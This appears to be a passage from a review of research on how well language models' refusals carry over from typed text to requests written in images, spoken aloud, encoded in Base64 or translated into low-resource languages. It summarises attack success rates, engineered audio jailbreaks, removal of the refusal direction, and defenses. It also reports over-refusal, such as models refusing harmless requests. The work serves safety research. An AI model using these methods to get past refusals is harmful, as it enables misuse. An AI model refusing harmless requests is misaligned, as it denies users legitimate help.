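The models also had trouble reading the pictures. Downer and colleagues included harmless questions as a control, and the models understood nearly all of them when typed but noticeably fewer when the key words were in a picture. The smallest VILA model did worst. A model that misses the key words can't tell that a request is harmful, so refusals would have fallen even if its safety training had carried over perfectly to images. To account for this, the team ran a second analysis of only the requests the model had understood, meaning that it had either refused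 or given a relevant answer. Refusals still fell, which suggests that confusion was only part of the cause.

An error in the conversion, however, probably made the test understate the difference. A person checked 80 converted requests and found that the program had left at least one harmful idea in the typed text of a quarter of them, so those requests were only partly hidden in the picture. Downer and colleagues expected the best commercial models to read the pictures without trouble, but they didn't test any.

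### Models that were safer with pictures

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, did test commercial models. They sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, once as text and then as pictures in twelve sizes of writing. They switched off the cloud provider's own filters for the three commercial models. The table takes the highest of the twelve image rates for each model, which favors the pictures:

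| Model | Typed (%) | Highest image rate (%) | Image minus text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral were more vulnerable to harmful requests in typed text than in images, and Qwen did about equally badly with both. None of the four was more vulnerable to images, the pattern FigStep is known for.

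The prompts favored text, though, because all of them were jailbreaks that people or programs had built for typed input. Almost a quarter contained strings of characters that a program had tuned against text models. On GPT-4o, the prompts with these strings succeeded 76.4 percent of the time when typed and 4.9 percent in a picture, which accounts for more than half of that model's overall gap between text and pictures. They also did much worse in pictures on Claude, but worked about equally well in both forms on Qwen. For the ordinary jailbreak prompts that made up most of the set, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 10.1 percent in text to 2.2 percent in pictures. Claude's fell from 42.8 to 21.0 percent on the same prompts, so the tuned strings explain only part of its gap.

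A much larger experiment also found that harmful requests succeeded more often, on average, as typed text than as writing in an image. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. It combined 272 harmful goals with six wordings and five accompanying pictures, and delivered each combination both ways, for a total of 16,320 prompts per model. Attacks succeeded 50.70 percent of the time when the instructions were typed and 40.59 percent when they were written in an image. The typed instructions also came with a picture, so the mere presence of an image can't explain the difference.

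Misreading explains a little of the difference between image and typed prompts. GPT-5, which graded the answers, labeled 4.14 percent of the image prompts and 0.37 percent of the typed ones as misunderstood. Without those prompts, the rates are 42.34 percent for images and 50.89 percent for typed text, and the difference shrinks from 10.1 points to 8.6.

The effect of pictures varied widely between models. Wang and colleagues give the size of each model's difference but not its direction. The three largest differences were 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. All three models must have been safer with pictures, because otherwise attack success across the 16 models could not have averaged 10 points lower with pictures. Across the other 13 models, pictures lowered attack success by only about 3 points on average. The wording of a request mattered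 far more than whether it was sent as text or as a picture, with over 40 points between the most and least successful wordings.

Both experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its results for typed requests and requests in images differed by 25 points in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment and by 0.8 in Wang and colleagues'. The different prompts probably explain part of this discrepancy. The presence of a picture may explain more of it, because Balakrishnan and colleagues sent their typed prompts without one, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank picture stopped every attack that had worked on the next version, Sonnet 4.6. If so, much of Claude's apparent resistance to requests written in images is a general tendency to refuse prompts with attachments, including harmless ones.

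### The reading threshold

A written-in-image request can only mislead a model that can read it. As a rough formula:

image attack success = r × c

Here r is the chance that the model reads the request correctly, and c is the chance that it helps with a request it has read. Suppose a model helps with 1 percent of typed requests but, because it has had no refusal training on images, with 40 percent of the requests it manages to read in images. If it reads one image in ten, its image rate is 4 percent. If better vision lets it read nine in ten, the rate rises to 36 percent, although the model is no more willing to help. Refusal training on images might then lower c to 5 percent and the image rate to 4.5 percent. The channel gap goes from 3 points to 35 and back to 3.5, so a small gap can mean either that the model is safe or that it reads images too poorly to be dangerous.

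Balakrishnan and colleagues' results fit the first half of this account. When the writing was too small to read reliably, attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 1.2 percent on Claude, 15.0 percent on Mistral and 23.9 percent on Qwen. Success rose steeply as the writing became legible, then leveled off at the rates in the table above. But GPT-4o and Claude leveled off far below their typed rates, so for them c was lower than the chance of helping with the same prompt in typed form. More legible writing narrowed the gap between image and typed attacks, but image attacks never became the more successful of the two.

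Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, varied reading ability in another way, by writing harmful requests in pictures in up to 12 languages. Two of their three models, PALO and Parrot, had learned to handle several languages mainly by training on translated examples at a late stage. When the requests were in English, these models gave unsafe answers to up to 35 and 39 percent of them. In Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, PALO's rate was between 0 and 4 percent, but it hardly ever refused. Instead, it described scenes that weren't there or produced incoherent text, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

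Their third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data at several stages and reads many scripts. Its unsafe rate was between 5 and 16 percent in every language. In English, which the older PALO could already read, this was well below PALO's highest rate. In Bengali, Hindi and Urdu it was above PALO's, because PALO's inability to read the requests had kept it from giving as many harmful answers. The formula predicts this pattern, though the comparison is between different models, not versions of one.

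Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL's safety is genuine because the model actively refuses requests. But it refused only 4 to 21 percent of them, and at least 63 percent of its answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. Many of these could be harmless answers to the benchmark's questions about politics and professional advice. In other cases, the model may have misread the request.

A model can also partly read the text in an image. Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 couldn't transcribe the writing in their test pictures. But when they matched the model's internal representation of a picture to the nearest words in its vocabulary, they found fragments such as "illegal" and "method". This partial reading was enough for LLaVA to give harmful help on 48 percent of the requests.

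Reading text in images accurately doesn't make a model safe. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5 both read the pictures accurately, but Qwen gave harmful help on 60 percent of the requests, more than any other model in the test, and InternVL on 22 percent. These figures don't support Ren and colleagues' suggestion that built-in text recognition makes models more resistant. Once a model can read the pictures well enough to understand the requests, the result depends on how far its refusals extend to what it reads in them.

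### Refusals in models from 2025 and 2026

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gives matched figures for ten open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. The test used 472 plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, and it included the blank-picture control that most others lack. In the image version, a neutral typed instruction asked for steps and the request itself appeared only as writing. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused:

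| Model | Typed, no picture | Typed, blank picture | Written in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
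| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 |

Three Qwen models of similar size allow us to roughly compare successive versions. When requests were put in images, refusals fell by 12 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and not at all for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with typed requests and no picture. Compared with typed requests and a blank picture, the drops were 6 points, 3 points and none. The two earlier models came out in 2025, so any gap this family had on plain requests closed within about a year. However, refusals still fell by 4 points for the variant of Qwen3.5 that reasons before answering.

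The choice of baseline matters a lot for some models. Gemma 4 seems to refuse 5 points more often when the request is in a picture than when it is typed alone, but the difference is only 1 point if a blank picture accompanies the typed request. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate falls 13 points against the typed request alone and 23 points against the typed request with a blank picture. It is the smallest model in the test and may have misread more of the pictures. The judge had to label every answer as a refusal or as compliance, so the figures can't separate misreading from harmful help.

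The researchers kept a request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it in typed form, which probably made the typed results look better than they would on a broader set. This tends to exaggerate any drop in refusals when the request is put in an image, so the absence of a drop in Qwen3.5-9B is more convincing. But the test covers only requests that most models recognize as harmful, so it provides little evidence about borderline ones.

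Qwen3.5-9B refused every written request when the user asked it to act on the writing in the picture, but it didn't do this by refusing everything with alarming words in it. The same test also paired the pictures of harmful writing with harmless typed questions unrelated to the writing. Qwen3.5-9B, the newer model, refused 10.6 percent of these questions, compared with 42.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

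## Experiments that speak the request aloud

A recording carries more than words, so a listener can often guess the speaker's age and mood, recognize an accent, and hear traffic or another person in the room. In a live call, the user can also interrupt, and the model may start speaking before it has worked out its whole answer, which gives a safety classifier less time to block the answer.

A transcription pipeline discards nearly all of this, so if the transcript is accurate, it should refuse spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones. A native speech model processes the whole recording. Some experiments on native models use ordinary speech to test whether refusals learned mostly from text carry over to audio. Others use recordings engineered to bypass the model's refusals, which test its resistance to a determined attacker who might have done just as well by typing.

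### Where the 69 percent figure comes from

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* that four open audio models gave at least one harmful answer in five tries to an average of 69 percent of spoken questions. On a single try, the average was 51 percent. They took 350 questions from the FigStep set, had a Google text-to-speech system read them aloud, and graded the answers with Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier.

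A typed instruction asking for detailed steps came with each recording. To separate its effect from the effect of speech, the team also sent the questions in typed form, both alone and with nearly the same instruction. These are the percentages of single tries that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | Typed, alone | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5 | 19.5 | 56.7 |
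| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9 | 62.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the four open models, the average rises from 19 percent for typed questions alone to 36 percent with the instruction and 51 percent in speech. The instruction therefore accounts for about half of the increase, much as FigStep's rewording inflated its gap between text and pictures.

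The rest of the increase comes mainly from the two Qwen models, which usually refused the typed questions. The SALMONN models are built on Vicuna, which had no specific refusal training, so they rarely refused to begin with, which left little room for an increase. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model in the test, almost never gave a harmful answer in any form, but Google's safety filter may have contributed to this result.

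Sound can also change a model's behavior when it carries no message. When Yang and colleagues attached silence or random noise to typed questions, the attack success rate on Qwen-Audio over five tries varied by up to 33 points. Blank pictures had a similar effect on image models. A fair comparison of spoken and typed requests therefore needs a meaningless recording attached to the typed ones.

### The same requests on twelve models

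*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave ten open and two commercial models 246 harmful requests, both typed and spoken in a synthetic American voice. Models that required audio received the typed version with one second of silence attached. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average success rate was 17.0 percent for typed requests and 21.5 percent for spoken ones.

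LLaMA-Omni accounts for nearly all of this gap. It gave harmful help on 9.6 percent of the typed requests and 58.9 percent of the spoken ones. The averages for the other eleven models are about 17.7 percent typed and 18.1 percent spoken. Some of those models also had gaps, but in opposite directions. VITA-1.0 was less safe with speech, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech, apparently because they understood it poorly.

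Peng and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how a model takes in sound. LLaMA-Omni turns a recording into a continuous stream of numbers for its language model. GLM-4-Voice cuts the recording into short pieces and replaces each with a token from a fixed list, so speech reaches the language model in much the same form as text. The researchers think the second design preserves refusals better, and they report nearly equal rates for GLM-4-Voice, 18.7 percent for typed requests and 19.5 percent for spoken ones.

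The evidence for this is thin. Another table in the same paper gives GLM-4-Voice's spoken rate as 26.4 percent, which would make its gap about 8 points. Qwen2-Audio, like LLaMA-Omni, uses a continuous stream, yet its rates were 6.9 percent typed and 7.3 percent spoken. So a continuous stream doesn't necessarily weaken refusals, and the model's training probably matters at least as much.

Results for Qwen2-Audio also varied widely with the test. It gave harmful answers to 28 percent of spoken requests on a single try in Yang and colleagues' experiment, about four times the rate that Peng and colleagues found. The two experiments used different questions and judges, and Yang and colleagues also used a setting that made answers more random and the typed instruction that asked for detail.

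The choice of voice made little difference on average. Across the twelve models, success rates with British, Indian and Australian accents were between 22 and 25 percent, compared with 22 percent for the American voice. Recordings by six human speakers gave 21.5 percent, so the synthetic voices do not seem to have distorted the overall result. The differences were larger for some models. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27 percent to about 40 percent with each of the three accents, while SALMONN's fell from 39 to 19 percent with the British one.

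### Spoken requests in other languages

A year before their study of training on harmless recordings, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, reported that multilingual speech succeeded 3.1 times as often as text. The figure is for German alone. They translated the 520 AdvBench instructions into five languages, tested five open models on typed and synthetic spoken versions, and graded the answers with Llama Guard 3. They picked models that already refused most spoken requests in English. The average percentages of harmful answers were:

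| Language | Typed | Spoken | Spoken minus typed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| French | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Italian | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Portuguese | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| German | 3.9 | 12.3 | 8.4 |

Across all six languages, spoken requests succeeded 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for text. Without German, the difference shrinks to just over one percentage point. In English, the difference is about nine answers out of 2,600, which could easily be due to chance.

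In German, changing both the language and the medium raised the success rate more than either change alone. Typing in German instead of English added 1.5 points, speaking English instead of typing it added nothing, and speaking German added 9.9 points. Roh and colleagues suggest that small transcription errors or a lack of safety training on audio could be responsible, but neither would explain why speech has almost no effect in Portuguese.

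Peng and colleagues found the opposite: success rates fell when they translated their spoken requests into other languages. They attributed this to the models' limited training in those languages. The two results are compatible, because Roh and colleagues chose models whose speech components could handle all six of their languages. As with writing in pictures, a model has to understand a request before it can give harmful help with it.

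In the 2025 paper, English requests spoken in voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean, succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, close to the rate for American English. When voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, read the English text, the rate was 11.4 percent. The two groups cover different accents, so they aren't directly comparable, but odd or garbled pronunciation seems a likelier cause of the increase than a foreign accent itself.

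### Commercial models in 2026

The best recent comparison comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, a different team from the one behind *MMJailBench*. They presented harmful requests in English and Chinese as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied speakers, emotions and background sounds. This part of the benchmark has 8,708 items. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers and failed any that contained usable harmful content. These are the refusal rates in English, in percent, including answers that steered the user toward something safe:

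| Model | Typed | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In English, no model's refusal rate fell by more than about one percentage point when the request was spoken instead of typed, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by almost 10. In Chinese, the largest drop was 4.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash with varied speech. There is no figure here for typed requests to GPT-4o-Audio, but OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4o found a gap of two points between typed and spoken requests.

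Known jailbreak wordings lowered refusals in both speech and text. Of the seven model versions that accepted text, six refused single-message jailbreaks more often when they were spoken than when they were typed, although the difference was sometimes tiny. In English, Gemini 3 Flash refused 47.7 percent of the spoken ones and 17.4 percent of the typed ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that models tended to give longer, more detailed harmful answers to typed requests and short refusals to spoken ones.

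Some of these refusals may reflect general caution about speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures over-refusal with spoken requests that sound harmful but aren't. Gemini 2.5 refused 66 to 69 percent of them, depending on the emotion in the voice, and Qwen3-Omni refused 45 to 50 percent. When the words were the same, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 percent of requests in a male voice and 41.8 percent in a female one. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often, so developers can't correct for these effects with the same rule in every model.

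A model can keep refusing harmful requests when they are spoken but stop refusing other requests that it would refuse in text. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format, check or save secrets such as passwords and account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 24 percent of cases in text and 78 percent in clean speech. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 69 to 90 percent, while the open models disclosed slightly less in speech. People may disagree about whether a model should refuse to repeat a user's own password, but Gemini 3 Pro did so far less often in speech than in text, while its refusals of requests involving crime and violence held.

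These experiments use recorded requests, which are simpler than a live call. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests live voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it measures task completion, not refusal of harmful requests. The agents completed between 42 and 68 percent of tasks with clean audio and between 29 and 43 percent in realistic conditions. Noise could also make refusals more or less likely, so scores from clean recordings may not predict how a product behaves on a noisy street.

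### Harm that a transcript does not contain

The second half of *VoxSafeBench* tests risks that are audible but don't appear in a transcript, such as when a child asks how to use a power drill or someone with slurred speech asks for driving directions. Wang and colleagues removed or rewrote any request whose words alone made a text model respond cautiously, so a classifier that reads only the transcript has no basis for flagging the final requests, however good it is.

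Native models can detect the missing information but often fail to use it. The researchers told all the models that the speaker and the background might matter, but GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked, and Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account in 39.5 percent of cases. The main problem was failing to use the child's voice, not failing to recognize it, since Gemini 3 Pro could tell a child from an adult 83 percent of the time when asked directly. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the speaker was a child, it responded suitably to 85 percent of the requests.

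A pipeline could use this by having its transcriber label children's voices. If the transcriber labeled them as accurately as Gemini 3 Pro recognizes them, and the text model handled the labeled requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro did, the pipeline would respond suitably about 71 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.85), compared with 39.5 percent for the native model. Without the label, the transcript would give the text model no reason to be careful.

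An adult who types a question about a power drill should get an answer, so these failures don't reopen a jailbreak that had been closed in text. The tests also rely on obvious, mostly synthetic cues. Human recordings changed the results for several other cues by at most about 3 points, but the team didn't repeat the child-voice test with real children.

A transcript can be wrong even when all the harm is in the words. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips if Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, mistranscribed more than 5 percent of the words. This removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent for varieties of Chinese. A transcript-based classifier in a real product would have to handle such speech. Leaving it out makes the benchmark cleaner but may hide failures that affect some groups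 of speakers more than others.

### Engineered recordings and the cost of defenses

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, May 2026) is a survey that sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the wording, the manner of speaking, the sound signal, or the model's internal representation of the sound. It also reports a test of ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a standard set. The test included no commercial models, and without a typed baseline it can't show whether attacks succeed more often in audio than in text.

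Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1 percent of the time on average. Rewriting the request before speaking it raised the rate to between 16.5 and 37.6 percent, but rewriting also helps attackers in typed text. The highest rate, 45.8 percent, came from an attack that tried up to 20 spoken versions of each request and was scored as a success if any of them worked.

Repeated tries, rather than a special weakness to certain voices, could account for much of that figure. If every try had an independent 7.1 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 77 percent of the time. Qwen3-Omni gave no harmful answers to the 100 plain recordings, but 24 of the requests got through in at least one of 20 versions. A chance of about 1.4 percent per try could produce that result. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the strongest engineered attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on average, so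 models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary speech can still answer a determined attacker.

Feng and colleagues tried two defenses. One was VoiceShield, a safety classifier that checks the recording itself. The other was a standing instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The average results, in percent, were:

| Defense | Harmful help, plain speech | Harmful help, plain speech and five attacks | Harmless requests refused |
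|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 4.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Standing instruction | 0.3 | 6.4 | 46.1 |

The instruction prevented most of the harmful answers, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield blocked openly harmful wording well but did almost nothing against the 20-version attack, which still succeeded 44.1 percent of the time.

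Delay was a much smaller problem than over-refusal. VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds to each request, while the models took roughly 2 to 6 seconds. It saved time on requests it blocked, because the main model did not have to answer them. The standing instruction seemed to speed up answers to accepted requests, but that comparison is based on only two requests that all ten models still answered.

Checking a model's written answer instead of the recording avoids many of the difficulties of speech. When Peng and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the models' answers, the success rate for unmodified spoken requests fell from 21.5 to 0.4 percent. Across all their attacks, including engineered ones, it fell only from 53.7 to 35.7 percent. They found little loss of usefulness, but they measured it with multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, which would rarely trigger a safety filter.

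Over-refusal also complicates comparisons between undefended models. In Feng and colleagues' test, MOSS-Audio-4B gave harmful help on 1 percent of plain spoken harmful requests but refused 56 percent of the harmless ones. Voxtral-Small gave harmful help on 19 percent of the harmful requests and refused only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Qwen3-Omni gave no harmful help but refused a quarter of the harmless requests.

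## Why refusals fail to carry over: the theory and measurements inside models

In 2023, GPT-4 refused nearly every harmful request in Italian but gave harmful help on half of them in Zulu. Most papers that try to explain such differences start from two reasons Wei and colleagues proposed that year for why refusal training can fail.

### Abilities that outrun refusals

One reason refusals fail to carry over is that a chat model has competing objectives. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can add a harmless-looking instruction about the answer's form that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. This works in English text as well as in any other channel. The rewording in FigStep and the typed instruction in Yang and colleagues' audio test may have worked partly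 this way.

The other reason is mismatched generalization, which occurs because pretraining covers more kinds of input than refusal training. If a model has learned to read and answer a kind of input that its refusal examples never included, it treats a harmful request in that form as it would any other request.

Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way to encode text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't follow the encoded requests, and 91 percent of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 could follow them, and it gave harmful help on 34 percent, compared with 3 percent of the same requests in plain text. Some of that rise came from an extra instruction about the format of the answer. Without it, the rate was 9 percent, or three of 32 requests, so the experiment illustrates the idea but gives only a rough measure of the effect.

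Claude v1.3, also from 2023, shows how narrow a fix can be. It refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, including some that worked on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

### When a gap should open

Mismatched generalization leads to a prediction about timing. The rough formula for written-in-image requests can be extended to any channel:

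attack success = a × (1 − s)

Here a is the chance that the model understands a request and can answer it, and s is the chance that its refusals extend to a request it has understood. As with pictures, a channel gap opens if better pretraining raises a while s lags behind, and it lasts until s catches up. The gap therefore starts when the model becomes able to understand and answer requests in the channel, which may be long before the developer announces support for it.

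Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve this by itself, because larger models gain new abilities that refusal training also has to cover. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms, including classifiers, should be as sophisticated as the model itself.

Mismatched generalization doesn't predict how far s rises without extra work. Earlier papers from OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed that safety training carried over to other languages. If a model forms similar internal representations of Yoruba and English, refusals learned in English could also work in Yoruba, and no gap would open. Unless someone can predict how far refusals will carry over, the theory is compatible with a large gap or none. It also doesn't explain why some models are safer outside English, as Grok was on translated requests.

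The first half of the formula has changed a lot. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions in many languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0 percent. In Swahili, they reach 99.2 and 94.0 percent.

The page has no older models for comparison, but *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports scores on the same test for three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They answered between 23 and 28 percent of the Yoruba questions correctly, about what guessing would score with four options. Multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes in Yoruba, but poor understanding can no longer account for much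 of the safety of a model like Fable 5.2 in that language, which now depends almost entirely on s.

### How to find a refusal direction

To find out why s is high in one language and low in another, researchers look inside open models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, the token's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a candidate for the refusal direction:

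r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

They computed a candidate for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that was best at stopping refusals when removed from the model and causing them when added, without disturbing much else.

In an invented example, a model represents each request with two numbers instead of thousands. If the harmful average is (6, 3) and the harmless average is (2, 3), then r, the difference between them, is (4, 0), and only the first number matters for refusal. Removing the direction sets that number to zero, so (6, 5) becomes (0, 5). Adding r to a harmless request at (2, 1) moves it to (6, 1), where harmful requests usually lie.

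The 13 models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the direction was removed, they answered most of them, and when it was added, they also refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These tests show that the direction affects what the model does. The difference between averages alone could not show this, because it could have reflected only the topics of the two groups.

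A model's detection of harm is also separable from its refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model classified the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A model can therefore fail in a new language either by not detecting that a request is harmful or by detecting the harm and answering anyway.

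### One direction in fourteen languages

The first large test across languages came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. (This is a separate paper from *MMJailBench* and *VoxSafeBench*, whose first authors are also named Wang.) They machine-translated harmful and harmless English instructions into 13 other languages and tested three small open models on 572 harmful ones in each. A safety classifier graded the answers after translation back into English. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models complied with in six of the languages:

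| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba stands out in all three models. But Llama also did much worse in Japanese than in Thai, even though Japanese has plenty of text available for training, so the amount of text isn't the only influence. A model can also comply without giving usable help, and models that score no better than guessing in Yoruba may write little in it that anyone could use.

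Wang and colleagues then removed the English refusal direction while the models answered in other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose in every language, and Gemma's rate in Yoruba rose from 57 to 87 percent. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma complied with no harmful requests in most languages, but it still complied with 28 percent of them in Yoruba.

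These models seem to use largely the same refusal mechanism in every language where they reliably refuse. The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one can be used in place of another. It doesn't explain why the shared mechanism so often fails to respond to Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues argue that refusals fail to carry over because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Harmful requests that the models did not refuse tended to lie between the two groups. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each request lies close to its own group and far from the other. Llama scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba.

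However, these scores can't explain the differences among the other languages. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. The researchers say that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight group that still isn't well separated from the harmless ones. Even if that's right, the score doesn't predict which languages are unsafe.

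### Harmful requests that score too low

Aziz and colleagues tested the other explanation in June 2026, using the same three models and 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in seven mid-resource languages, and 43.9 percent in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

They calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activations extend along that direction. They then measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The result was above 85 percent in most languages, and far above chance even in the worst cases, including many where the models usually complied.

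Both the scores and the refusals depended on the language. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 1. In Khmer, harmful requests score around 4 and harmless ones around −3. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is the same in both languages, but the model doesn't refuse the harmful requests in Khmer.

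If that is the cause, a correction for the shift should restore refusals without teaching the model anything new about harm. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. When it judged the request harmless, they removed the direction. The model's weights stayed the same, unlike in the more usual repair by retraining. These are the average refusal rates, in percent:

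| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmful, low-resource, corrected | Harmless, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The correction recovered about 85 percent of the lost refusals in Gemma, 60 percent in Qwen and 30 percent in Llama, with little increase in over-refusal except in Qwen. It increased response time by at most about 2 percent. The examples in the target language were essential for Llama, because without them the correction made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it was uncorrected.

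The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94 percent were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68 percent were requests that the classifier had correctly flagged but Qwen answered even with the direction added. Llama's failures split about evenly between the two causes. A shifted score is therefore a good explanation for most of Gemma's failures but only part of the explanation for Qwen's and Llama's.

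In Yoruba, the failure looks more like confusion, which the averages don't show. Uncorrected Qwen refused 43.5 percent of the harmful requests and 39.8 percent of the harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful. After the correction, it refused 87.2 percent of the harmful requests, but also nearly half of the harmless ones.

### Directions from languages with few refusals

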